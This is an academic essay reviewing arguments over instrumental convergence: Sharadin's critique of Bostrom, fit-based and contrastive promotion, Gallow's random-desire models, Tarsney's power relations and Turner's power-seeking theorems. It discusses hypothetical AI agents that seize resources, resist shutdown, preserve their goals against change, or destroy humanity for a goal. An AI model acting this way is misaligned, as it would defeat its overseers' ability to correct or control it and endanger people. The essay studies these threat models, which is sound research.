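Sharadin accepts promotionalism, so he attacks the other premise, that acquiring extreme levels of resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligent agent might have. He argues that neither probabilistic accounts of promotion nor their main rival, the fit-based account, supports this premise. On the fit-based account, an action promotes a goal by making the world fit it more closely.

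### Extreme resources rather than what?

Probabilists have turned to contrasts because every fixed baseline they tried seemed to give the wrong result in some cases. If an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action, promotionalism implies that instrumental reasons are comparative too. Snedegar (2013), in *Contrastive Reasons and Promotion*, illustrates comparative reasons with an example from Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. A friend's birthday is a reason to bake her a chocolate cake rather than a meatloaf, but not rather than a lemon cake.

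Bostrom's second premise is therefore incomplete. The full premise would be that acquiring extreme resources rather than doing X promotes almost any goal, and the conclusion would be that almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than do X. Sharadin argues that no choice of X makes both the premise true and the conclusion alarming.

He compares this with an argument that a man called Brett has a reason to cook and eat people, almost whatever his goals are. The premise is that eating people rather than poison promotes almost any goal Brett might have, since the poison would kill him. That is true, but it shows only that Brett has a reason to eat people rather than poison. This reason makes him a danger to others only if people and poison are likely to be his only options.

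If X is acquiring no resources at all, the premise is very plausible, but the conclusion, like the one about Brett, is not very frightening. It applies only when an agent must choose between acquiring an enormous amount and acquiring nothing. Sharadin thinks agents will rarely, if ever, face that choice, whereas Bostrom's thesis was about a wide range of situations.

Sharadin adds that we could prevent such choices by giving every agent, human or artificial, a basic income that guarantees it a moderate level of resources. He means that if a basic income would remove the danger, that danger can't be the one Bostrom had in mind. He isn't recommending a basic income as a safety policy.

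Now suppose that X is acquiring a moderate amount. If people are safe only if the agent stops there, then a reason to acquire an extreme amount instead is alarming. But Sharadin thinks the premise is now false. If your goal is to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, you are just as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. And if your goal is to belong to the middle class, extreme resources get in the way.

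In the invented example of the three agents, we can measure how much extreme acquisition helps by subtracting one chance of success from another:

| Goal | Extreme rather than no resources | Extreme rather than moderate resources |
|---|---|---|
| Buying gum | +0.89 | 0 |
| Computing digits of pi | +0.50 | +0.20 |
| Staying middle class | −0.20 | −0.90 |

Compared with acquiring nothing, acquiring extreme resources promotes two of the three goals. Compared with acquiring a moderate amount, it promotes only one.

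We can reach this result without accepting contrastive promotion. If we compare the weights of two reasons on Bedke's formula, the baseline cancels out and we get the same differences. Elson also ranks actions by the probability of success, so on his view too the agent that wants gum has no more reason to acquire extreme resources than moderate ones. Bostrom's argument therefore faces much the same problem without contrastive promotion, although Sharadin presents contrastive promotion as what undermines it.

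### What a chooser would compare

The case of Brett is persuasive partly because he can nearly always find a sandwich, which would serve almost any goal better than people or poison would. With resources, though, a moderate amount is better than an extreme amount for some goals and worse for others. So the analogy shows that Bostrom has to name an alternative, but not that he can't find a troubling one.

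An agent deciding what to do would also compare all of its options, not just two. If it always picks the option with the best chance of success, it will pick a dangerous one when its best dangerous option beats its best safe one. In the example, the pi agent would seek extreme resources, and the agent that wants to stay middle class would stop at a moderate amount.

The agent that wants gum has no reason to prefer taking everything to taking a little, or the reverse. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because if the agent cares only about gum, something trivial could decide which it does.

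The choice between everything and nothing may also be more common than Sharadin suggests. Suppose several agents compete, and each will seize whatever the others leave. An agent that aims for a moderate amount might then end up with nothing, so its real options would be close to everything or nothing. A basic income would help only if somebody could protect it from the agent's rivals.

### Goals that are never quite certain

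Sharadin's claim about gum requires the two chances of success to be exactly equal. On the contrastive view, any difference would mean that the action with the higher chance promotes the goal rather than the alternative action doing so. A defender of Bostrom can reply that the chances are hardly ever exactly equal. For example, a million dollars would help if the shop had just raised its prices, or if you dropped your only dollar down a drain.

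Bostrom's example of a paperclip agent that is never fully certain how many paperclips it has made relies on the same idea. If extreme resources made the gum-buying agent even slightly more likely to buy its gum, the 0 in the table would become a small positive number, and that agent would have a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones.

This is a good reply to the claim that there is no such reason, but it also limits how strong the reason can be. If a moderate amount of resources gives an agent a chance p of success, more resources can improve that chance by at most 1 − p. For the gum, 1 − p is 0.01, so the reason to go beyond a moderate amount has at most a hundredth of the weight of the reason to buy gum.

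The reply also works better for goals without a deadline. The paperclip agent can always make another paperclip if it discovers a mistake. But the goal in Sharadin's example is to buy gum right now. An agent who makes a million dollars first will miss the chance to do that, and checking for mistakes afterward won't help.

Even for a goal with no deadline, a tiny gain is worth pursuing only if the attempt carries an even smaller risk. So whether acquiring resources helps or hurts the goal on balance depends on how dangerous it is to acquire them.

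### Having resources and trying to get them

Sharadin admits that his examples involve easy or humble goals, and that Bostrom mostly relies on open-ended goals such as calculating the decimals of pi. An agent with that goal could apparently always use more resources, for example to build larger data centres to store the digits or to research superconductors that would make its computers more efficient.

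He concedes that a superintelligent agent with an open-ended goal would be scary if acquiring extreme resources does promote such goals. But Bostrom, whose conclusion is about superintelligent agents in general, would also have to show that enough of them have such goals.

Sharadin then questions whether the concession is necessary. Having extreme resources may well be better for computing pi than having moderate ones, but the premise is about trying to acquire them. He says he would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them. Pursuing extreme resources is usually harder, and failing can be more devastating than any failure to acquire a moderate amount. So it isn't obvious that trying to acquire them makes an agent more likely to achieve even an open-ended goal.

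A simple model shows when this matters. Suppose a moderate amount of resources is there for the taking and would give the agent a chance m of achieving its goal. Having an extreme amount would give it a higher chance, e. But the attempt to acquire that much fails with probability r, and failure leaves the agent with no chance at all. Trying for extreme resources then gives the agent a chance of (1 − r) × e, which is better than m only if:

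r < 1 − m/e

For the gum, m is 0.99. Even if extreme resources would guarantee success, the agent should try for them only if the risk of failure is below 1%. For the digits of pi, m is 0.30. If having extreme resources would double that chance to 0.60, the agent should try for them as long as the risk is below one half. (A risk of one in six would give it the 0.50 chance it has in the example.)

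So the distinction between having and acquiring matters a lot for easy goals but much less for hard ones, where the agent has little to lose. This is awkward for Sharadin, who introduces the distinction to deal with hard goals like computing pi.

His remark about not wanting to pursue millions is also weaker than it looks. Most people who pursue a fortune give up things they care about, such as time, sleep and friends. An agent that cares only about pi has nothing else it cares about to give up, so only the risk of ending up with fewer digits could deter it. If it can keep its moderate holdings while it tries for more, it may lose very little by failing unless somebody retaliates.

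Bostrom could add, plausibly, that a superintelligent agent would be good at acquiring resources safely, which makes r small. But greater ability also raises m. An agent that could take over the solar system without much risk could presumably also buy gum with a dollar. For easy goals, both the risk and the room for improvement shrink as the agent becomes more capable, and we can't say in general which will be smaller. But if a moderate amount of resources would leave even a brilliant agent far short of its goal, the room for improvement stays large while the risk shrinks, so Sharadin's distinction gives little reassurance about such agents.

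### Promotion as fit

Some open-ended goals are a problem for all probabilistic accounts. Pi has infinitely many digits, so if an agent's goal is to calculate all of them, its chance of success is zero whatever it does. On a probabilistic account, nothing promotes this goal, although the agent seems to get a little closer to it with every digit. The agent in the example has a different goal, since it wants to calculate only a vast number of digits.

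Goals that we can approach but never achieve are the main motive for fit-based promotion. *Problems for pure probabilism about promotion (and a disjunctive alternative)* (Sharadin 2014), an early statement of the view, gives the example of a person who wants to have no desires. She can never satisfy this desire, because as long as she has it she has at least one desire. But suppose Buddhist training would take her from 511 desires to 499. Sharadin thinks she has a reason to do the training because it promotes her desire to have none. Similarly, someone who wants to live forever has a reason to take a pill that would give her another thousand years.

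The explanation starts from the idea that beliefs and goals have opposite "directions of fit". A belief is supposed to match the world, while someone with a goal tries to make the world match it. Some possible worlds match a goal better than others, so each goal G puts worlds in an order:

- w₁ ≿ w₂ means that w₁ fits G at least as well as w₂ does.
- w₁ ≻ w₂ means that w₁ fits G strictly better, so that w₁ ≿ w₂ but not w₂ ≿ w₁.

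An action A then promotes G if and only if:

w(A) ≻ w(@)

Here w(A) is the world that results from the action and w(@) is the actual world beforehand. In an example from Sharadin's paper on convergence, Sia wants to count all the grains of sand on a beach. A world in which she has counted 99% of them fits her goal better than one in which she has counted half. Each grain she counts improves the fit, and so promotes her goal.

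### Whether we can promote the impossible

DiPaolo and Behrends (2015), in *Reason to Promotion Inferences*, object that the person who wants no desires probably also wants fewer desires. The training would fully satisfy that second desire, so we can explain her reason to do it without saying that it promotes a desire that can't be satisfied. If we stipulate that she doesn't want fewer desires, she no longer obviously has any reason to do the training. They recommend checking for desires "in the neighborhood" before deciding which desire an action promotes.

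Sharadin replied to this objection in *Checking the Neighborhood*. As Sharadin and Dellsén summarise the reply, we would still need to explain why it is rational for her to have the neighbouring desire, and the best explanation is that having it promotes the original one. Elson has a simpler explanation, that both desires have the same source. For example, someone with a religious conviction that satisfying desires is bad will want to satisfy none of them, and also to satisfy as few as possible.

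Lin tries to exclude the neighbouring desires. Suppose a man wants all of his desires to go unsatisfied, has no related desire, and could take a mildly unpleasant pill that would frustrate many of his desires. Lin thinks the man has more reason not to take the pill, however mild the unpleasantness, and concludes that the impossible desire gives him no reason at all.

Sharadin and Dellsén don't share this intuition. They also imagine a second pill that would frustrate one more desire than the first. Lin has to say the man has no more reason to take the second pill than the first, which they find bewildering. Elson finds it "wholly natural" and calls the result a stalemate. Sharadin and Dellsén add that even if Lin is right that the unpleasantness always prevails, the impossible desire might still provide a reason, but one that is always outweighed by reasons from desires people can satisfy.

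Elson then describes cases in which someone desires an impossible goal without desiring outcomes close to it. In one, Elson is in Montreal and longs to drive across Canada and watch the sun set over the Pacific, but the world has only enough fuel left for the drive to Saskatchewan. Driving there would make the world more like one in which the journey ends at the Pacific, but it would be pointless. In another, someone's greatest wish is to visit another star. She has no reason to take the lift to the top floor of a tall building, even though doing so would bring her slightly closer to one.

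These are better counterexamples than the earlier ones, because it is hard to feel any pull towards Saskatchewan. A defender of fit could say that being stuck there doesn't resemble watching a Pacific sunset in any way that matters, but would then need an account of fit on which having 499 desires is part of the way to having none, while being in Saskatchewan is not part of the way to the sunset. DiPaolo and Behrends note that fit is especially hard to apply when a goal isn't about a quantity. Sharadin acknowledges that we can't always tell which of two worlds fits better. For example, a person who wants coffee may not know whether instant coffee will do until someone hands her a cup.

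The goals that matter most to Bostrom are mostly about quantities, such as digits, paperclips and grains of sand. So it is fairly clear how to order worlds by how well they fit those goals, even if the theory has problems elsewhere.

### Whether resources improve fit

Sharadin argues that extra resources do not by themselves make the world fit a goal more closely. Suppose you have a million dollars and want a stick of gum, and someone offers you another dollar. A world in which you have the extra dollar fits your goal exactly as well as the actual world does, because your goal isn't about dollars. More generally, suppose we rank possible worlds by how many resources an agent has in them. Unless the agent's goal is itself about resources, we have no reason to expect the higher-ranked worlds to fit it better than the lower-ranked ones. On this view, it is not true that acquiring extreme resources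 promotes almost any goal, so the second premise is false.

Bostrom's premise can't be rejected just because extra resources don't improve fit, as an example from Sharadin's own 2014 paper shows. Sharadin wants to go to the State Fair, the only way to get there is to drive, and the car has no petrol. He has a reason to fill the tank. But being at home with a full tank fits his desire no better than being at home with an empty one. Extra resources fail to improve fit for the same reason that the petrol does. If fit were all that mattered, Bostrom's premise would be false, but Sharadin would also have no reason to fill the tank.

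The verdict also depends on how much of the future we include when we compare worlds. If we include everything that follows from the action, Sharadin probably gets to the fair in a world where he fills the tank, and Sia probably finishes the beach in a world where she acquires a fleet of counting machines. Sharadin's verdicts make sense only if we stop the comparison soon after the action.

The 2014 paper accounts for the petrol case by allowing an action to promote a desire either by improving fit or by raising the probability that the agent will satisfy the desire. Resources can then promote a goal in the second way. Sharadin replies that anyone who reintroduces probability to defend Bostrom will again need a baseline, then contrasts, and will then face the original dilemma. That seems right, but it means that fit-based promotion adds no obstacle of its own, and whether the argument succeeds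 still depends on the comparison with moderate resources.

### Expected fit

Sharadin and Dellsén later gave up the view that either way is enough, because it gives the wrong result when the two conflict. Annie wants 100 chocolate bars and has 49. Someone offers to swap all 49 for one ticket in a 100-ticket lottery with a prize of 100 bars. If she accepts, her chance of having 100 bars rises from zero to 0.01, so the swap promotes her desire on the earlier view. They think this result is clearly wrong, since she will almost certainly end up with no chocolate.

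They combine fit and probability into a single measure, the expected fit of an action A with a goal G:

EF(A, G) = the sum, over all possible outcomes o, of P(o given A) × F(o, G)

F(o, G) ranges from 0, if outcome o completely frustrates goal G, to 1, if o completely satisfies it. Doing A rather than B promotes G if and only if A has the higher expected fit, that is, EF(A, G) > EF(B, G). If we measure fit by the proportion of the 100 bars Annie has, keeping her chocolate has an expected fit of 0.49 and swapping it has an expected fit of 0.01. Filling the petrol tank now counts as promotion, because it raises the chance of an outcome that fits well.

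Elson objects that this doesn't allow for all-or-nothing goals. For instance, a town may have a strong reason to build a bridge and no reason to build half of one. Sharadin and Dellsén could perhaps reply that half a bridge doesn't fit the goal at all, although it looks more like a bridge than a river with no bridge does.

Dellsén's *Promoting Scientific Progress* gives a similar account of science, on which promoting progress roughly means increasing expected progress. This separates what promotes progress from what progress consists in. A grant for a new telescope could promote progress by making discoveries more likely, even though the grant isn't itself a discovery. Resources could serve Bostrom's agents in the same way.

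Expected fit is in fact kinder to Bostrom than probability was, since it applies even to the goal of calculating all the decimals of pi. But it also raises a question about how the agent measures fit. Because fit can never exceed 1, each extra digit must eventually add less and less. Suppose, as an illustration, that the fit of an outcome with n digits is n/(n + 1 trillion), and that the agent has two options:

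- Acquiring moderate resources would certainly give it 9 trillion digits, a fit of 0.9.
- Trying for extreme resources would give it 999 trillion digits if it succeeds, a fit of 0.999, and none if it fails.

Trying for extreme resources rather than moderate ones promotes the goal if the attempt has a 95% chance of working, which gives it an expected fit of about 0.949. It doesn't promote the goal if the chance is only 90%, which lowers the expected fit to about 0.899.

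If we replace the 1 trillion in the formula with 1,000 trillion, the fit of 9 trillion digits drops to about 0.009 and the fit of 999 trillion digits drops to about 0.5. The agent should then try for extreme resources even if it has only a 2% chance of getting them. Both formulas rank worlds with more digits above worlds with fewer. Sharadin and Dellsén let the measure of fit vary from one agent to another, depending, for example, on how much the agent cares about fully satisfying a desire. So even if we know that an agent wants as many digits of pi as possible, we can't tell how much risk it has reason to take to get them.

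If the risk is low enough, however, both versions of the agent have a reason to choose extreme resources over moderate ones. Bostrom had already described the danger from such an agent by comparing its options. In a passage that Sharadin quotes, Bostrom allows that cooperating with people might be the best way for an agent to calculate pi. But if the agent came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". Bostrom is comparing destruction with cooperation by the expected number of digits, which is close to what Sharadin and Dellsén recommend. Contrastive promotion therefore does not undermine his warning about this agent, only the claim that an agent with almost any other goal would have the same reason.

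## Whether convergence can be squared with the claim that any goal is possible

According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent could have almost any goal. The conclusion of the convergence argument is that agents have certain reasons almost whatever their goals are. These claims can seem to conflict, and philosophers have raised three separate worries that are easy to confuse.

### From any goal to no shared reasons

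Some actions might promote nearly every goal, as pressing Sharadin's magic button would. For this reason, he thinks the simplest worry about convergence is too quick. The worry is that if an agent's instrumental reasons depend on its goals, and its goals could be anything at all, then we can't say anything informative about those reasons.

Orthogonality and convergence are consistent, because an agent could have any goal even if most goals call for some of the same means. Suppose a driver lives on a small island with one bridge to the mainland. She could be going anywhere, but she will probably need the bridge, since nearly everywhere is on the mainland.

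Orthogonality guarantees that convergence has exceptions, because if an agent can have any goal, it can have the goal of owning nothing. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose only goal is to kill herself, and who can do so straightaway. In another case, Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, and hoarding resources would delay her. These cases refute the claim that every possible agent has a reason to survive or to acquire resources, but not the claim that almost every goal gives an agent such a reason.

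### Two kinds of intelligence

Another worry concerns the word "intelligence". Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, discuss an argument whose premises are orthogonality and what they call the singularity claim, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The singularity claim is about general intelligence, the human kind and more of it, while orthogonality is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal.

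Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. An agent with general intelligence could presumably reflect on its goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see this as a waste of a life, so it is no longer obvious that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal. An agent with only instrumental intelligence might keep any goal, but Müller and Cannon doubt that it would threaten humanity. A chess program can play very well without knowing anything about the world beyond the board, and they ask how it would come to consider that world.

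Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible can consider whether to care about ecosystems instead. But while it deliberates, it still judges the future by the number of paperclips, so it will usually keep its goal. In Häggström's exception, a more powerful AI kidnaps the paperclip AI, threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip AI adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees.

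The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. By definition, then, a paperclip maximiser won't be talked out of its goal, but the agents people build may not be maximisers in this sense. Häggström also leaves open some questions about whether objective moral truths exist and could move an intelligent agent.

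None of this shows that orthogonality conflicts with convergence. Bostrom uses "intelligence" in the instrumental sense in both theses, and Müller and Cannon argue that orthogonality conflicts with the singularity claim, not with convergence. Häggström even uses convergence to defend orthogonality, since he relies on goal preservation, which is on Bostrom's list of convergent values (and which the timing problem calls into question). But if Müller and Cannon are right about reflection, strange goals could be possible but rare among highly intelligent agents, because those agents would tend to give them up. That would matter for convergence, which depends on how common different goals are.

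### How common a goal is

The orthogonality thesis does not imply anything about how common any goal is. Its name may mislead people, because statisticians often call variables orthogonal when they are uncorrelated. Readers can easily mistake the claim that intelligence could go with any goal for the much stronger claim that it is equally likely to go with any goal.

Convergence, by contrast, is a claim about "almost any" goal, so it needs some measure of how common goals are. Counting goals can't provide one, because Gallow proves that if two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. To say what share of an infinite collection has some feature, we have to decide how to spread probability over it, and the answer can depend on what we decide. For example, suppose a square has sides of up to two metres. The chance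 that its area is below one square metre is a half if we spread the probability evenly over lengths, but a quarter if we spread it evenly over areas.

A referee suggested to Sharadin that most of the goals we can expect a superintelligent agent to have might require extreme rather than moderate resources. He replies that nobody has given a reason to believe this, and that it conflicts with Bostrom's argument, which is supposed to remain agnostic about the agent's goals. The first reply is better than the second, because we can be agnostic about something and still assign probabilities to it, as when we say that a die probably won't land on six. But it is much harder to say how to spread probability impartially over all possible goals than over the six faces of a die.

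### Drawing desires at random

Gallow makes the most detailed attempt to reconcile convergence with the claim that any goal is possible. Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that if people build Sia, a hypothetical superintelligent AI, without carefully designing her desires, we should treat those desires as a random draw from all possible desires. Gallow then asks what an instrumentally rational agent with random desires would probably choose.

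In the model, Sia's desires give each possible world W a number D(W), which is higher the better W satisfies her. A world is a complete history, so it includes what Sia does as well as what comes of it. She chooses the act A with the highest expected utility:

EU(A) = the sum, over all worlds W, of P(W given A) × D(W)

Desires count as randomly drawn if our probabilities for them meet three conditions:

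- We expect every world to satisfy Sia equally well.
- For each world, she is as likely to like it more than we expect by a given amount as to like it less by that amount.
- Learning how much she likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much she likes the others.

If Sia makes a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one is seizing every power station on Earth and the other is dancing the Macarena. When there are more than two acts, none has more than an even chance of being her favourite, because she must prefer her favourite to each of the others. Gallow also proves that each of n acts has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being her favourite, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four.

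Within these limits, Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an act that could lead to many worlds is an average, in which good and bad worlds tend to cancel out. An act that leads to one particular world can't benefit or suffer from averaging, so it is more likely to be either the best or the worst thing on the menu. If Sia's liking for each world follows the same normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to:

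√(the sum, over all worlds W, of P(W given A)²)

Suppose one act would certainly lead to a particular world, and each of two others would lead to one of four equally likely worlds. This quantity is 1 for the first act and 0.5 for each of the others. Sia then has about a 40% chance of choosing the first act and a 30% chance of choosing each of the others. The bias is therefore small. In one of Gallow's own examples, the chances are 38%, 33% and 29%.

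Two other biases appear when Sia makes a series of choices. One is a bias towards keeping later choices. Suppose someone offers her a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when she takes one. The first prize has only a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so she will wait on the first day nine times in ten. Gallow shows that this bias doesn't depend on how she plans. A "resolute" agent chooses a whole plan at the start and sticks to it, and most plans begin with waiting. A "sophisticated" agent predicts what she will choose later, so she compares the first prize with the best of the rest.

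Sia also tends to preserve her desires, for a similar reason. Suppose she will soon choose between a and b, but could first change her desires so that she would certainly choose a. Since worlds include her desires, there are three possible outcomes: a with her old desires, b with her old desires, and a with her new ones. She can get either of the first two by keeping her desires, but only the third by changing them. If each of the three is equally likely to be her favourite, there is a two-thirds chance that she keeps her desires. Gallow claims only that the chance is above one half in this decision, and expects the same to be true in many others.

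### Why these biases fall short

Gallow concludes that Bostrom's thesis contains some truth but is "mostly false", and that the three biases at best weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. One reason is that a bias can make an act more likely without making it likely. If you ask people to pick a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either.

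The biases also don't match Bostrom's list very well. A more intelligent Sia might do things she can't yet foresee, so enhancing her own intelligence may leave more to chance. A world without people might be more predictable, but a plan to get rid of them could depend heavily on how they fight back. Without people, she might also face fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on us.

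A bias towards later choices is not a bias towards survival, because the option that leaves more choices open can also be the more dangerous one. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. A resolute Sia is much more likely to start with roulette than with the safe option, because many more plans start that way. It is hard to take this example as a forecast about any real agent.

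Gallow calls goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, and allows that Sia might resist being shut down by people who want to change her desires. But people could also be useful to her, depending on what she wants. Gallow knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions Sia might face, and so can't say how often any of the biases would matter.

### A missing bicycle

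When Gallow posted a draft of the paper online, one commenter objected that none of its models included anything like acquiring resources or improving technology. The commenter proposed a model in which an agent makes a million small changes to the world, but can first develop technology that makes later changes larger. The commenter's point was that most agents would surely develop the technology first, whatever they wanted.

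Gallow answered that the aim was to prove things about every decision, not to model a particular one, and that each of any two complete plans is equally likely to be the better one. There may be more plans that begin with gaining power, but those plans may also leave more to chance, and Gallow didn't know which bias would be stronger in the commenter's model.

The commenter replied that we should ask whether the best of all the plans is likely to begin with developing the technology, rather than compare plans two at a time. This seems right, and the game with ten prizes illustrates why. In any pair, each plan is equally likely to be the better one, but nine of the ten plans begin with waiting, so the best plan probably does too.

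But the objection needs more than this, because technology can make actions more effective without increasing their number. Suppose Sia has ten moves along a road. On foot, she can go up to a metre with each move. If she uses her first move to fetch a bicycle, she can go up to five metres with each of the other nine, and she has the same number of moves to choose from as before. If she cares only about ending up as close as possible to some random spot within 50 metres, the bicycle will serve her better about four times in five. But if her desires give a separate random score to every sequence of moves, as Gallow's conditions imply, fetching the bicycle is no more likely than any other first move to begin her favourite sequence.

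The disagreement is about which desires to treat as typical. Gallow's third condition makes it very unlikely that Sia will want anything like counting sand. A sand-counter likes a world with a million counted grains about as much as a world with a million and one. Under Gallow's condition, knowing how much Sia likes one of these worlds gives us no information about how much Sia likes the other. Another commenter made this complaint, and it is serious if we want to know about agents with recognisable goals. But anyone who drops the condition has to say which worlds count as similar, and is then no longer agnostic about what the agent wants.

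### Power as a range of options

Tarsney tries to assume less. He represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. A strategy for moving through the tree gives each outcome a probability, and he calls this set of probabilities a lottery. Roughly, an agent has more power when it can choose from more lotteries.

He also assumes less about the agent's random goals. He requires only that swapping the values of any two outcomes doesn't make a set of goals more or less likely, that the probabilities don't rule out any set of goals in advance, and that the agent has zero probability of being indifferent between all outcomes. His theorems cover every probability distribution over goals that meets these conditions, which partly answers the worry that different measures give different results.

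Tarsney then defines four ways in which one option, X, can give an agent more power than another, Y:

| Relation | X gives more power than Y if | An agent with random goals |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | The agent can get every lottery from X that it can get from Y, and at least one more | Is more likely to choose X |
| Interiority | The lotteries available from X extend beyond those available from Y in every direction | Chooses X with probability 1 |
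| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion would hold if we relabelled the outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose X |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority would hold if we relabelled the outcomes | Is more likely to choose X |

Survival fits the first relation if we idealise a little. A dead agent has only one lottery available, and a living agent could usually get the same one by doing nothing. Free information fits too, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. Tarsney thinks resources such as money and energy may satisfy the second relation, but he calls this connection more tenuous because it assumes that resources help with any end.

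Gallow warns that results of this kind can be true but uninteresting. If power means being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up, it is of course useful to have, but so are free birthday candles. Tarsney replies that his theorems also show that an agent will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that gives it more power, in the sense of interiority, than another.

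Even so, the two strictest relations will rarely apply, as Tarsney admits, because real choices nearly always rule out some possibilities. They never apply if outcomes include how the agent brought them about, as Gallow's worlds do, because different choices then can't lead to the same outcome. An agent might then dislike seizing power in itself. Tarsney accepts that no goal would be absolutely convergent in that case, but suggests that an agent we know nothing about is just as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it.

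He also proves that no complete ranking of options by power can do what we would want. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. With one option, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. With the other, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. Now compare an agent that is happy with nine of the outcomes and an agent that is happy with only one:

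| Agent | Chance of a good outcome after ruling one out | Chance of a good outcome after favouring one |
|---|---|---|
| Happy with nine outcomes | 1 | 0.92 |
| Happy with one outcome | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easily pleased agent prefers the first option and the other agent prefers the second. We can't say which option gives more power, in a sense that would predict what agents choose, until we know which kind of agent is more common. The agents that want gum and those that want digits of pi differ in a similar way.

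Tarsney concludes that we may learn little from convergence about agents in a world like ours, where seeking power is risky and often means giving up things like a quiet life. We learn more about an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would tempt most agents unless they already expected to do very well without it, or pursuing it had very serious drawbacks. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power should worry us. But he doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

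### What power-seeking theorems assume

Other formal results start from narrower assumptions. In 2015, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modelled a universe divided into regions, with an agent that adds up the value it finds in each. If the agent is indifferent to a region, it will take resources from there whenever that lets it gain more elsewhere. It will also take resources from a region it cares about if the gain elsewhere is larger than anything it could lose there.

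In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) finds the first result plausible but not very surprising. He cares little about coffee beans, for example, and grinds them up every morning. The model takes as given how much the agent cares about each region. If the agent's designers made it care a great deal about the region where people live, it would prefer to bring resources into that region.

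Alexander Turner and colleagues published a more sophisticated theorem in 2021. They take a set of rewards for different states of the world, consider every way of reassigning those rewards among the states, and ask what most of the resulting agents would do. Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off or carry on to a fork, where it can go left or right. If the rewards for being off, going left and going right are 0, 1 and 2 in some order, then being off is best in two of the six possible orders, and the agent avoids being switched off in the other four.

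This gives the same two in three as Sia's choice about her desires, because in both cases one branch contains two of the three possible outcomes. Thorstad objects that swapping rewards around ignores the people who choose them. We want to know what will happen given the choices designers will actually make, and designers who wanted an agent to accept being switched off wouldn't pick one of the six orders at random.

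Designers might still fail to give the agent the goals they intended. Thorstad replies that this claim needs an argument, because the theorem doesn't show it. Many of these models also assume that the agents have no moral motives, and that assumption needs an argument too. He also notes, as Müller and Cannon do, that such arguments often treat an agent as clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand or respond to the reasons against doing so. These are good reasons not to treat the theorems as forecasts, but they don't show that designers will succeed.

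### From goals to choices

Turner has since argued that knowing an agent's goals isn't enough either, because we also need to know how it turns goals into actions. In his example, someone in a hallway has time to go through only one of two doors. One leads to apples and the other to bananas, and each locks once the person is through. The building makes it impossible to have both fruits, whatever the person thinks, but it doesn't determine which door they choose.

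The same is true of dangerous plans. The world determines how much an agent would have to give up to act safely. If a task could not be done safely, any agent that succeeded would do it dangerously. If safe ways were just as good and easy to find, the danger would come entirely from how the agent chose between plans. In cases between these two, the danger depends on whether the agent would accept a lower chance of success in return for safety. Turner calls how an agent makes these choices its "psychology", and thinks that even arguments about the space of possible plans rely on assumptions about it.

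One reader replied with a comparison to gas. If you close a door between two equal containers, you can be confident that you won't trap more than 55% of the particles on one side. Hardly any arrangements of the particles are that lopsided, which is a good explanation of why you won't, even though in principle you could by moving the door with extreme precision. Perhaps the fact that most successful plans are dangerous could similarly explain why an AI would choose a dangerous one.

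This is a fair reply to someone who says only that an AI could choose a safe plan. But we trust the explanation about gas because we know that closing a door doesn't ordinarily sort the particles. Training routinely sorts agents and plans, and developers try to make it favour safe ones. Whether they succeed well enough depends on the training, and we can't work it out from the number of dangerous plans or from the orthogonality thesis.

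A defender of convergence therefore needs more than promotionalism and orthogonality. One option is to defend a particular distribution over goals and an account of the choices agents will face. Tarsney shows that even weak assumptions about the distribution yield some convergence, but only where we can rank the options by power. The bicycle example suggests that stronger results need stronger assumptions, for instance that agents care about where they end up and not how they get there.

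The other option is to study how agents acquire their goals. Gallow accepts that if people train Sia for a particular task, she may be more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the other things she could want. Orthogonality still gives us reason not to assume that a clever agent must have decent goals, but we can't use it to predict which goals training will produce. Developers who train agents to finish small jobs quickly may get goals like buying gum, while those who train agents to get as much of something as possible may get goals like computing pi.
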